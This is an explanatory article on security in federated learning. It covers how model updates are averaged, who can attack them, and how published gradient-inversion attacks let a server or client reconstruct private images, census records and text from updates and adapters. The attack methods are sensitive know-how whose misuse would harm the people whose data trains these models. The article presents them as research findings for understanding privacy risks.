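# Security and forensics of model updates exchanged between client devices and servers

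## How devices and servers exchange model updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread across many devices or organisations. A server sends each participant a copy of the model, each participant trains that copy on its own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it mainly for phones, and hospitals and banks have since built their own versions.

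The participating devices are called clients, and the server's copy of the model is called the global model. Each client returns a model update, a list of numbers that records how much local training changed each part of the model. The client computes this update from private data, so the update can reveal some of that data. The server also doesn't control the clients, so a client can send an update that damages the model for everyone. Engineers have partial defenses against both problems, but these interfere with each other, because encryption that hides honest clients' updates from the server also hides malicious ones.

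### Why a company would train on devices

The usual alternative to exchanging model updates is to copy everyone's data into a data centre and train there. McMahan and colleagues gave the phone keyboard as an example of where this is a bad idea. A model that suggests the next word needs examples of what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. Public text is a poor substitute, because people write differently to their friends than they do for Wikipedia. Nobody has to label the typed data by hand either, because the correct answer is the word the person types next.

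Institutions often face legal obstacles to sharing data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes companies and hospitals that would all gain from a model trained on their joint data but cannot share the data itself. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) adds that robots and sensors may lack the bandwidth to send everything they record.

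McMahan and colleagues made the original, fairly modest privacy argument that an update cannot contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if the model works from simple word counts, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

### One round, step by step

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. To reduce the loss, training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

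Federated training repeats this process in cycles called rounds. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran federated training on Android phones.

A phone contacts the server only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi. Tens of thousands of phones may check in during one time window. The server picks a few hundred and tells the rest when to try again. The chosen phones download the current global model and a plan that specifies the computation to run. Each phone runs the plan on examples that an app has stored locally, such as the suggestions it showed and whether the user accepted them. The phone then uploads the result, which ranges from kilobytes to tens of megabytes, and deletes its temporary files. The server combines updates as they arrive and ignores phones that miss the deadline. If too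 few phones report, it abandons the round and leaves the global model unchanged.

Google's server kept individual updates in memory and wrote only the combined result to permanent storage. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted to leave no log of per-device updates for an intruder to steal, but this also left investigators no log for tracing a bad update to its source.

Training one model takes many rounds. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical ranges of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and 1 to 10 days in total. Users never get suggestions from the half-trained models. Engineers test the finished model and release it in stages, so they have some chance of catching a bad model before it reaches everyone.

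### How the server averages the updates

The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Suppose m clients report in a round. Client 1 trained on n₁ examples and moved some parameter by Δ₁, client 2 trained on n₂ examples and moved it by Δ₂, and so on, and n is the total number of examples. The server changes the parameter from w to

w′ = w + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / n

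so a client with twice as much data counts twice as much. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' whole models, which comes to the same thing because every client started from w.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, a weight of 1.0. Three clients with 100, 100 and 200 examples return changes of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1 to that weight. The server multiplies each change by the client's number of examples and adds the results: 100 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.1 = 30. It divides this sum by the total of 400 examples to get an average change of 0.075, so the new weight is 1.075. A real system does the same calculation for millions of parameters.

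The clients report their own example counts, and the server cannot check them because it cannot see the data. If the second client claimed 1,000 examples rather than its actual 100, the average would be about −0.046, and the weight would go down instead of up.

Averaging neural networks can work poorly unless they start from the same parameters, so it matters that every client in a round begins from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

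"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" compares FedAvg with a simpler scheme, FedSGD, in which each client computes one gradient over its data and sends it to the server. A FedAvg client takes many training steps before it replies. With 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over the data, it takes 300 steps. The extra work was meant to save communication, the expected bottleneck, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. It also changes the information a server could use to infer a client's data. A FedSGD gradient is a direct function of that data and of a model the server knows exactly. With FedAvg, the server knows the client's model before and after the 300 steps, but not the models in between.

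### Phones, institutions and adapters

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo and cross-device settings, which use the same kind of round but otherwise have little in common. A cross-silo setting typically has 2 to 100 clients, each a named institution, and nearly all of them are always available. A cross-device setting may have up to ten billion clients. The server keeps no identifier for them, 5% or more of the participants drop out of any given round, and a typical device takes part only once.

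That last assumption is an idealisation. In one training run for Google's English keyboard model, a single phone could have joined as many as eight of the first 5,000 rounds, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The contrast is still large, and it matters for forensics. An operator that suspects one of six hospitals can examine all of that hospital's past updates, if the operator kept them, and then call the hospital's IT department. The operator of a phone system may have received only one update from a device it cannot identify.

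Updates also differ in size. A full update contains one number per parameter, which is manageable on a phone for a keyboard model but impractical for a large language model. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice* that working systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, mainly because of the limited memory and processors of phones. Institutions have better hardware, but they can still make updates much smaller by exchanging adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a client trains while the large model stays frozen. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of parameters as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 256 times fewer.

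Cancer researchers are starting to exchange model updates. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) spent 2025 testing whether its network could connect to three cancer centres. In 2026, it is funding four centres to combine LoRA adapters that each centre fine-tunes on its own data (NCI, 2026).

*Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) surveys close relatives of federated learning in which a small model on the device and a large one in the cloud improve each other. The large model passes knowledge about the task to the small one, which adapts to its user and answers without contacting the data centre. The device can send back its results, new samples that are not sensitive, features (a model's internal summary of an input), or updated parameters. Much of the motive is to reduce the cost of cloud requests. The phone maker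 Vivo estimated that 300 million users each making ten requests a day would cost it around 30 million yuan daily. Updated parameters sent by the device are model updates in the sense used here and carry the same risks. If the device sends samples instead, privacy depends on how well the sensitive ones are filtered out.

### Systems in use in 2026

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, is the longest-running public example, and it has just changed in a way that affects much of what follows. In the older system, phones computed gradients and uploaded them. Daly and colleagues report that training a Japanese language model this way took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each, over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million available phones, 8.5 million contributed, 6.5 million received work but never finished any, and the rest never received any.

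In the new production system, described in September 2026, the phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them to a trusted execution environment on the server, a hardware-isolated area that can prove to outsiders which code it runs. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the examples. For the Japanese model, the server gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters.

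The phone in this system no longer produces a model update; the gradient exists only inside Google's hardware. A malicious phone can still upload false examples, but it can no longer craft a gradient by hand. The system therefore relies more heavily on the hardware. In 2019 Avent and colleagues called sending raw examples to such an environment "strongly dispreferred" to sending gradients, because more would leak if the hardware's protection failed. Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage co-wrote both that survey and the 2026 paper. In between, Google loosened the definition of federated learning. The 2019 definition required raw data to stay with the client, whereas the one Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024 requires instead that clients control which computations may use their data.

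Users may not have noticed the change. Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* says that federated learning is on by default and "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". That statement is accurate for the older system, but it is true of the new one only if text that Google cannot decrypt does not count as sent.

The Cancer AI Alliance is a good example of the progress institutions have made, with a working platform and real patient records but only trial projects so far. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in the alliance, reported in March that the group had spent a year building the platform and was now trying out eight projects on de-identified records from four centres. Dana-Farber, another member, says the projects draw on data from more than 1 million patients.

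### Who can attack, and what each attacker sees

The list below follows the threat models of Avent and colleagues and adds the network attacker from *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024). It assumes the basic scheme, in which clients send plain updates that the server can read.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every update in every round, and the global model it sent out | Store and analyse everything, while following the protocol |
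| Dishonest server | The same | Also send out altered models, choose who takes part, and invent fake clients |
| Malicious client | The global model in each round it joins | Corrupt its own training data, or send any update it likes |
| Eavesdropper on the network | Traffic between client and server | Read or alter messages that nothing protects |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers, or its parameters if it runs on a device the user controls | Probe it for traces of training data, or for inputs that fool it |

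Daly and colleagues explained in 2024 that an "honest-but-curious" attacker can store and study whatever the server receives but cannot change what the server runs. The term describes a level of access, so it can apply even if the company means well. An employee with permission to read memory fits the description, and so does an intruder who has not managed to install new code.

A dishonest server is much harder to defend against, partly because it chooses which clients take part. In the three-client example above, a server that can see only the weighted sum, 30, can still work out the third client's update if it secretly runs the first two. It knows that they contributed 20 and −10, so the remaining 20 came from the third client. Dividing by that client's 200 examples gives an update of +0.1.

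Clients are weaker in one respect because they do not see each other's updates. But anyone who receives the global model in two successive rounds can subtract the earlier model from the later one to get the average update. The roles can also overlap. Avent and colleagues consider an attacker who watches the server while controlling some fraction of the clients.

Ordinary transport encryption, the kind used by banking websites, protects a model update only while it travels between client and server. The two agree on secret keys, so someone listening on the Wi-Fi gets scrambled bytes, and the receiver can detect whether a message was altered on the way. The listener can still tell that a phone contacted the server, when, and roughly how much it sent. Google's system encrypted all its traffic this way from the start, as Bonawitz and colleagues note. But the server decrypts each update to add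 it up, and at that moment anyone who can read the server's memory can read the update. For this reason, Google's design included an additional layer called secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

Encryption also does not stop a malicious client from sending a poisoned update. Google wanted phones to take part anonymously and so could not ask users to log in. Instead, it used Android's attestation feature to check that a genuine phone was running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only "some protection" from this, and they did not address the case of someone who buys many genuine phones and feeds them misleading input.

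### Why it matters that clients' data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn independently from the same source. If a company pooled all its users' data and distributed it among clients at random, each client would hold a fair sample. Federated data are not IID because each client's data reflect one person or one hospital. McMahan and colleagues warned that the loss on one client can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall loss.

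Avent and colleagues classify differences between clients' data by what varies. The inputs can vary, as when two people write the same word with a different slant. The frequency of labels can vary, as with kangaroos, which appear almost only in photographs from Australia or zoos. The same label can go with different inputs, since parked cars are covered in snow only in some places, and the same input can call for different labels, since people in different regions finish a sentence differently. Some clients have far more data than others. The mix of clients also changes by the hour because phones charge at night, so each round draws mostly on the part of the world where it is dark.

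All this makes it hard to tell an honest update from a malicious one. In the worked example, the second client returned −0.1 while the other two returned positive numbers. That client might be an attacker, or it might equally be the only one whose user types in another dialect. If so, a server that discards its update makes the model worse for everyone who types that way. An attacker can also avoid detection by keeping malicious updates within the range of honest ones. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) review more than 200 papers and conclude that non-IID data make poisoning easier and undermine the aggregation rules meant to resist it. They also find a privacy risk, because an attacker can use the differences between clients to work out whether a particular record was in the training data.

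Most experiments on these questions use simulated clients, because researchers rarely have access to real ones. They usually divide a standard dataset so that each simulated client gets an uneven share of the labels. Avent and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this captures only one of the differences above, and that nobody had properly characterised the mixture found in real federated data. A filter that separates honest from malicious updates in such a simulation may therefore rely on a pattern that is much less clear on real phones.

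## What a server can reconstruct from a client's update

An honest-but-curious server has the global model it sent out and the update the client returned. If the client took one plain training step, the update is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate (the step size), with the sign reversed. A server that knows the learning rate can divide by it and flip the sign to get the gradient. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested this on a sketch-recognition model, and the gradient derived from the update exactly matched the one inside the client.

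The server can try to reconstruct the training data from the gradient, a technique researchers call gradient inversion. It may recover anything from a vague outline to every word the client trained on, depending mainly on the model and how much data went into the update.

### The exact leak in a linear layer

A linear layer consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and adds one more number called the bias. With three inputs, its output is

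y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Let g be the rate at which the loss changes as y increases. A small increase in the bias b raises y by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is g. A small increase in w₁ raises y by x₁ times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. The gradients for the three weights together are therefore the input multiplied by g:

(gradient for the weights) = (gradient for the bias) × (x₁, x₂, x₃)

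The server has both gradients, so it can recover the layer's input by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are (1.0, 1.5, −0.5), the input was (2, 3, −1). The answer is exact up to rounding. If the layer is the first in the network and the input is a patient's record, the server recovers the record itself. From a deeper layer, it gets only the network's internal summary of the record.

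The division fails when g is zero. This happens often because many networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. If the ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero, that neuron has zero gradient for that input. But a layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the server needs only one that was active.

Batches offer more protection. Suppose the client computes one gradient over two examples, the input above and a second input, (0, 1, 5). The second example also has a bias gradient of 0.5, so its weight gradients are (0, 0.5, 2.5). Adding the two examples' gradients gives weight gradients of (1, 2, 2) and a bias gradient of 1, so the division returns (1, 2, 2), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. (Clients usually send the mean rather than the sum, but the factor of one half cancels.) *No More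 Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, each neuron gives a weighted mixture of the examples that activated it.

Different examples activate different neurons, however, so the server gets many different mixtures. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) used the pattern of active and inactive neurons to separate them. Earlier attacks by an honest-but-curious server were exact only for a single example. SPEAR recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs exactly, though only from fully connected networks, which consist of linear layers like the one above. The batch must also contain fewer examples than there are numbers in each input. This is easy with photographs, which contain many thousands of numbers, but harder with rows from a 20-column spreadsheet.

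### Gradient matching

Most networks are not a single linear layer, and for years the usual attack was a search. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced it in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server looks for made-up data x′ with labels y′ that would have produced the gradient g it received. It minimises

‖ gradient of the loss on (x′, y′) − g ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two gradients. The search starts from random noise. The server runs the noise through the global model, computes the gradient, and measures how far this is from the client's gradient. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, and repeats. The procedure is ordinary training turned around, with the model held fixed and the data changing.

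Zhu and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,200 iterations on images and 100 on text. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, with a few stray pixels. Handwritten digits on a plain background were the easiest to recover, and faces took longer. The attack worked at any stage of training. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues compared the directions of the two gradients instead of the distance between them, and added a preference for smooth images. Perifanis and Pavlidis credit this version with reconstructing ImageNet-scale photographs from realistic updates. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who later found that the reported strength of such attacks depended heavily on favourable assumptions, such as small batches and labels already known to the attacker.

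Large batches make the search harder because each example adds unknowns while the gradient stays the same size, so many different batches can produce nearly the same gradient. Diana and colleagues report in their review that even recent versions degrade sharply on batches of more than 256 ImageNet images.

Reconstruction is harder when the client trains for several local steps before sending its update, because the server never receives the intermediate models. To match the final update, the server has to simulate all of the client's local training on made-up data and guess which examples were used in each step. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step using earlier gradients, also make the gradient harder to recover from the update.

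A reconstruction can closely match the client's gradient and still be wrong. Perifanis and Pavlidis had a client train only the last layer of a model, which held 1.3% of the parameters, on five sketches. Their server recovered all five labels, though only with a tuning constant in a narrow range; a simpler rule recovered four. It then searched for the drawings and reduced the mismatch between gradients from 10.86 to 0.0156, but the results were tidy textbook shapes. Where the client had drawn a single diagonal stroke and labelled it a triangle, the server produced a neat triangle. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the drawings averaged 0.130, and by pixel error an all-black picture would have been closer to the originals. Many different sketches produce nearly the same gradient in the last layer, so the search could not distinguish between them.

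### Text and the span test

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding table that has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, only the rows that the client's text used have non-zero gradients, so these gradients show the server which words occurred, but not in what order. Clients can avoid this leak by freezing the embedding table. McMahan and colleagues had already noted the same leak for models based on word counts.

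Gradient matching can recover text without the embedding table's gradients, but it struggles because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed in small steps. The search therefore adjusts a row of numbers for each token and then picks the nearest real token, which tends to find the right words in the wrong order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) alternated this search with a second one that rearranges the tokens. From a batch of two sentences, the attack recovered "mary is shorter than five feet" perfectly, but it returned "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?"

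*DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) instead uses algebra and can reconstruct tokens exactly. The model represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension. The first attention layer, which combines information across tokens, multiplies these vectors by a table of weights. The gradient for that table has the same form as in the linear layer above, so each of its columns is a weighted sum of the client's token vectors.

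The server cannot undo these sums directly, but it can use them to test guesses. The span of a set of vectors is every vector that can be made by scaling them and adding them together. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, and the signals propagated back from the loss for each token are independent of one another, the columns of the gradient have the same span as the client's token vectors. The server computes the vector that each token in the vocabulary would have and measures its distance from this span. The distance is zero for every token the client used and almost never zero for other tokens.

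An example with d = 3 shows why the number of tokens matters. Suppose the client's text has two tokens with vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their span is a plane. A candidate token with the vector (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) is 0.9 away from that plane, so the server rejects it. If the client adds a third token with the vector (0, 0, 1), the span becomes all of three-dimensional space. Every token in the vocabulary then has a distance of zero, and the test can't reject any of them. The same happens in a real model once the batch contains d independent token vectors. The smallest GPT-2 model has a hidden dimension of 768, so 48 sentences of 16 tokens each are enough to reach that number.

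Below the limit, the server still has to put the tokens in order, which it does using the second layer. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2, a token's second-layer vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The server can therefore build each sentence from left to right, keeping only the beginnings whose vectors lie in the second layer's span. DAGER recovered batches of up to 128 sequences almost perfectly this way. Encoder models such as BERT are harder because every vector depends on every token in the sentence, so the server has to test complete sentences. For one modern encoder, a batch of two 16-token sentences would allow about 10³⁵ arrangements.

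### Mixed documents and imprecise gradients

DAGER is weak on long batches, where its test loses power and its search becomes slow, and on slightly inexact gradients. Two attacks published in 2026 each address one of these weaknesses.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an attack for large batches of long documents. An attention layer consists of many smaller parts, called heads, each with its own slice of the gradient. The attack scores every token in the vocabulary by how well it fits these slices, and keeps the best few thousand instead of applying a strict test. It then assembles these tokens into candidate sentences, using a language model to favour fluent ones. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the client's. To find this set, it picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the client's, subtracts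 that candidate's contribution, and repeats on what is left.

Li and Li tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores for film reviews on GPT-J-6B. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap between recovered and original words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| 8 | 69.3 | 88.4 |

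Both attacks could handle a single long document, but mixing several documents made reconstruction harder. DAGER tended to merge reviews that began alike or to repeat plausible words, while SOMP separated the reviews better. At 16 reviews, Li and Li report scores of 76.4 for SOMP and 31.6 for DAGER. They label these ROUGE-L, which also rewards correct order, but their ROUGE-L figures for four and eight reviews are identical to the ones they elsewhere call ROUGE-2, so the exact measure is unclear. They also report recovering meaningful text from batches of 128, but give the scores only in a graph.

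The attack also takes little compute. On GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took between 11 and 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card, depending on how broad the search was.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) handles inexact gradients. DAGER accepts or rejects each token using a very strict threshold, so a small error in the gradient can make it reject every correct token. TIGER instead minimises the distance from the span. It starts with a random vector, moves it step by step towards the spans of the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest token in the vocabulary. An error that would make a strict test fail in one layer matters less when all 15 layers move the vector in roughly the right direction.

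On Gemma-3-4B, a text generator, TIGER scored 99.1 on batches of four 16-token passages, compared with 90.6 for DAGER. On batches of eight, TIGER scored 92.2 and DAGER 85.8. When the gradients used BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training large models, TIGER's score on four passages fell to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. TIGER also keeps working when the client adds a little random noise to its gradients.

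For encoders, TIGER recovers the whole batch at once. It adds a second condition, that the recovered tokens together account for the entire span, because otherwise the search tends to find the same sentence several times. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, with batches of 16 passages, it scored 60.3, compared with 23.3 for LAMP, an older gradient-matching attack. Recovering about 60% of the words is a serious leak, though many of them came back out of order when the passages were longer.

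Kalikman and colleagues help the attacker by assuming that the server knows how many passages the batch contains and how long each one is. They averaged each result over only ten batches. Their largest batches for Gemma-3-4B had 128 tokens in total, far below the model's hidden dimension, and they acknowledge that the attack loses its signal as the token count approaches that dimension.

The limit may not hold for long. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), published in November, describes an attack designed for batches with more tokens than hidden dimensions, which even another client could carry out. Everything the attack recovered was correct, but we can't tell from that how much it missed. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), published the same month, also combines span constraints from several layers,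 and treats TIGER's restriction to text as a limitation.

### Updates that contain only adapters

Institutions that fine-tune large models often exchange only adapters. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that some adapters leak the training text, even though the attention layers stay frozen and the server never gets the gradients that DAGER needs.

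Their attack applies to bottleneck adapters, which compress each token's vector into fewer dimensions and then expand it again. The compression step is a linear layer with a bias, so the division from the start of this section works on it and gives one mixture of the client's token vectors per neuron. The server computes the span of these mixtures and tests the vocabulary against it, much as DAGER does. This gives an unordered bag of words. The server then builds sentences from the bag, discards those that fail checks of grammar and meaning, and tests the rest against the gradients of an adapter deeper in the model.

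The attack recovered virtually everything from batches of up to eight sentences on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, recovery was still perfect at 128 sentences. On GPT2-Large, it was perfect at 128 for short sentences from a grammar dataset, but on two sets of film reviews the score fell from 100 at 32 sentences to zero at 64.

Long batches are harder to reconstruct with GPT-2, and the width of the adapter probably matters more here than the direction of the model's attention. A layer with k neurons gives at most k mixtures, and Chen and colleagues prove that the attack can identify at most k tokens. In these tests the adapters were half as wide as the model, which gives 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. Narrower adapters leaked less. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 makes long batches harder because its attention looks only backwards, but this can't be the whole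 explanation, because Qwen's attention does too.

The attack doesn't carry over directly to LoRA, the kind of adapter that the four cancer centres funded by NCI are combining. LoRA's thin tables are usually far narrower, so each layer leaks correspondingly less. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA updates from BERT and RoBERTa that recovered four tokens from each layer's gradients when the tables had a width of 4. An attacker can recover more by combining layers, so a narrow LoRA adapter reduces the leak but doesn't prevent it.

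*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA updates from image models. The server gives the model extra trainable parameters that encode the position of each part of the image, which makes the images easier to recover. The paper classes this server as honest-but-curious because it tells clients about the design and then follows the protocol. This is a loose use of the term, since the server has chosen a model that leaks more. However, a client would have little reason to object, because the extra parameters also improve accuracy.

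### Knowing that a reconstruction is correct

An attacker can often judge a recovered photograph or sentence by looking at it, but this doesn't work for tables of numbers. If an attack returns a record of a 43-year-old who works 38 hours a week, nothing in the record shows whether it describes one real person or mixes data from two. Diana and colleagues argue that this has made tabular data look safer than it is, and they designed an attack that can certify its own results.

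The attack needs a dishonest server because it alters the parameters that the client receives. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The shared weights give each of the client's records a single score, and the biases give each neuron a different cut-off. A neuron responds only to records that score above its cut-off. The server corrects the gradients of two neighbouring neurons for scale, then subtracts one from the other to get a weighted sum of the records that fall between the two cut-offs. If the sum is zero, the gap is empty. Otherwise, the server places new cut-offs inside the gap in the next round.

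To find out whether a gap contains one record or several, the server randomly changes the last layer's weights between rounds, which changes how heavily each record counts in the sum. If the gap contains a single record, the sum changes only in length, but if it contains two, their proportions change and so does the sum's direction. A simple algebraic test detects the difference, and the server then recovers the lone record by division.

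Diana and colleagues tried this on a client with 2,048 records from US census income data. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. The best earlier attack of this type took 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the ideal setting for the data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart.

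The client in this experiment computed one gradient per round over all its records, which never changed. A hospital that takes part throughout training might come close to these conditions, but a phone that joins once or twice would not give the server enough rounds.

### What weakens these attacks in practice

The amount of data behind an update is the best-supported protection, with both a mathematical reason and experimental evidence behind it. A hospital that trains on 1,000 notes of 500 tokens each puts 500,000 tokens into one update, over 120 times the hidden dimension of GPT-J-6B. None of the text attacks above has been shown to work near that scale. A phone that trains on 20 short messages is much more exposed, since the attacks succeed well within the range of a few hundred tokens. The protection also depends on the client's data, so a hospital with only a few patients who have a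 rare disease is less protected.

Local training steps appear to protect a client's text less in practice than in theory. Li and Li let a GPT-2 client train on film reviews for several passes before it sent its update. SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 99.1 after two passes, 95.3 after ten and 95.7 after twenty. The learning rate was low, so the model's weights probably changed little and the update still resembled a single gradient. Li and Li don't state in their appendix how many reviews the client held, which makes it hard to apply the result to a client with thousands of documents. Still, the result shows that switching from FedSGD to FedAvg does not by itself keep text private.

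How much freezing parts of the model helps depends on which parts remain trainable. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, the server could not recover drawings from the last layer alone, but it still recovered the labels, and the test used only one batch of five sketches. Adapters can leak whole sentences, even though they leave even less of some models trainable.

Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting, also makes it harder to reconstruct text from the gradient, because the server doesn't know which neurons were off. Feng and colleagues searched for the pattern of inactive neurons along with the text. With dropout on and the embedding table frozen, their attack beat the best earlier one by up to 48.5 percentage points. Many older attacks had been tested only with dropout off, so their failures under realistic settings reflect the weaknesses of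 those attacks more than the safety of the settings.

Some systems send only the largest entries of each update to save bandwidth. Chen and colleagues tested this against their adapter attack by setting the smallest entries to zero. The attack still recovered about 60 to 65% of the text with 90% of the entries removed, and about a quarter with 99% removed. Recovery fell below 5% only when the client removed 99.9% of the entries, which left the update of little use for training.

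## What a dishonest server or another client can learn

An honest-but-curious server can only study the updates that normal training produces. A dishonest server can also alter the model before sending it out, so that each client's update keeps its training examples separate instead of mixing them. Other clients see less because they receive only the combined model, but they can still recover some of the training data.

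### How one altered layer separates a batch

Large batches protect clients because each neuron's gradient mixes many examples. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) showed that a server can undo much of this mixing by placing one specially built linear layer at the front of the network.

The neurons in this layer all share the same weights and differ only in their cut-offs. Diana and colleagues later used the same kind of layer on census records. For photographs, the weights can compute a picture's average brightness, so a neuron with a cut-off of 0.3 responds only to pictures brighter than 0.3, and only those pictures affect its gradient.

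Suppose a client trains on four photographs with brightness 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.65, and the cut-offs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The gradient of the 0.1 neuron contains all four photographs, and the gradient of the 0.3 neuron contains all but the darkest. Subtracting one from the other leaves the darkest photograph, multiplied by an unknown number. The same subtraction on the bias gradients gives that number, so

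(difference in weight gradients) / (difference in bias gradients) = the photograph

The 0.3 and 0.5 neurons yield the second photograph in the same way. The two brightest photographs both fall between 0.5 and 0.7, so the server gets only a blend of them. The subtraction works cleanly if the next layer treats all these neurons alike, which the server can also arrange.

The server sets the cut-offs so that a picture is equally likely to fall into any of the bins between them. It needs only a rough estimate of how bright the client's pictures are, which it can get from a small set of similar pictures. Fowl and colleagues calculated that 156 bins in front of a standard image network would let the server recover exact copies of more than half the photographs in a batch of 64. They cite 28% of a batch of 48 as the best earlier result for attacks that don't modify the model. To recover just one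 picture from a very large batch, the server can use a single narrow bin. If the batch has 4,096 pictures and each has a 1 in 4,096 chance of landing in the bin, the chance that exactly one does is about 37%.

The dishonest party could be an outside company using the platform. Fowl and colleagues were thinking partly of services that let such companies train their own models on users' devices. The company could choose the model's layers and parameters, but it couldn't change the code on the phone to send the photographs directly.

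### Attacks that add no layer

An extra layer at the front of a network is easy to notice. Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, and have linear layers only near the end. From those linear layers, the server recovers only the network's internal summary of a picture.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, showed how to turn that summary back into a picture without adding a layer. The summary can contain fewer numbers than the picture, so many pictures fit it. But real photographs can be built from relatively few wave patterns, so the server looks for a combination that matches the summary with as few patterns as possible. To make this easier, it fills the first convolutional layer with random weights and sets the later ones to pass their input through unchanged. It separates the examples in a batch with cut-offs, as Fowl and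 colleagues did.

On batches of 256 ImageNet pictures, the reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 41.6, compared with 14.9 for Fowl and colleagues' attack. Each extra 10 points means a tenfold smaller squared error. But Gong and colleagues ran the older attack without its added layer, which put it at a disadvantage. Their own networks had only four layers, and their FedAvg test used local batches of eight pictures. They also assumed that clients would reject a changed architecture but accept any parameters, and did not test whether a client could detect altered parameters.

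*MAUI* (2025) assumes a more restricted attacker. Clients train only the final classification layers, the server sees only those layers' gradients, and the parameters it sends must pass an anomaly detector.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes how a dishonest server can attack clients that fine-tune language models. The server sends an adapter that looks ordinary but stores traces of different training examples in different neurons, then calculates the client's text directly from those traces. Clients who fine-tune with adapters expect the server to send extra layers, so the adapter is less likely to arouse suspicion than an unexpected layer at the front of an image network.

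### Whether clients can detect an altered model

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that these attacks are not a serious threat in practice, because an attack that recovers a lot of data either leaves visible marks on the model or works only under unrealistic conditions.

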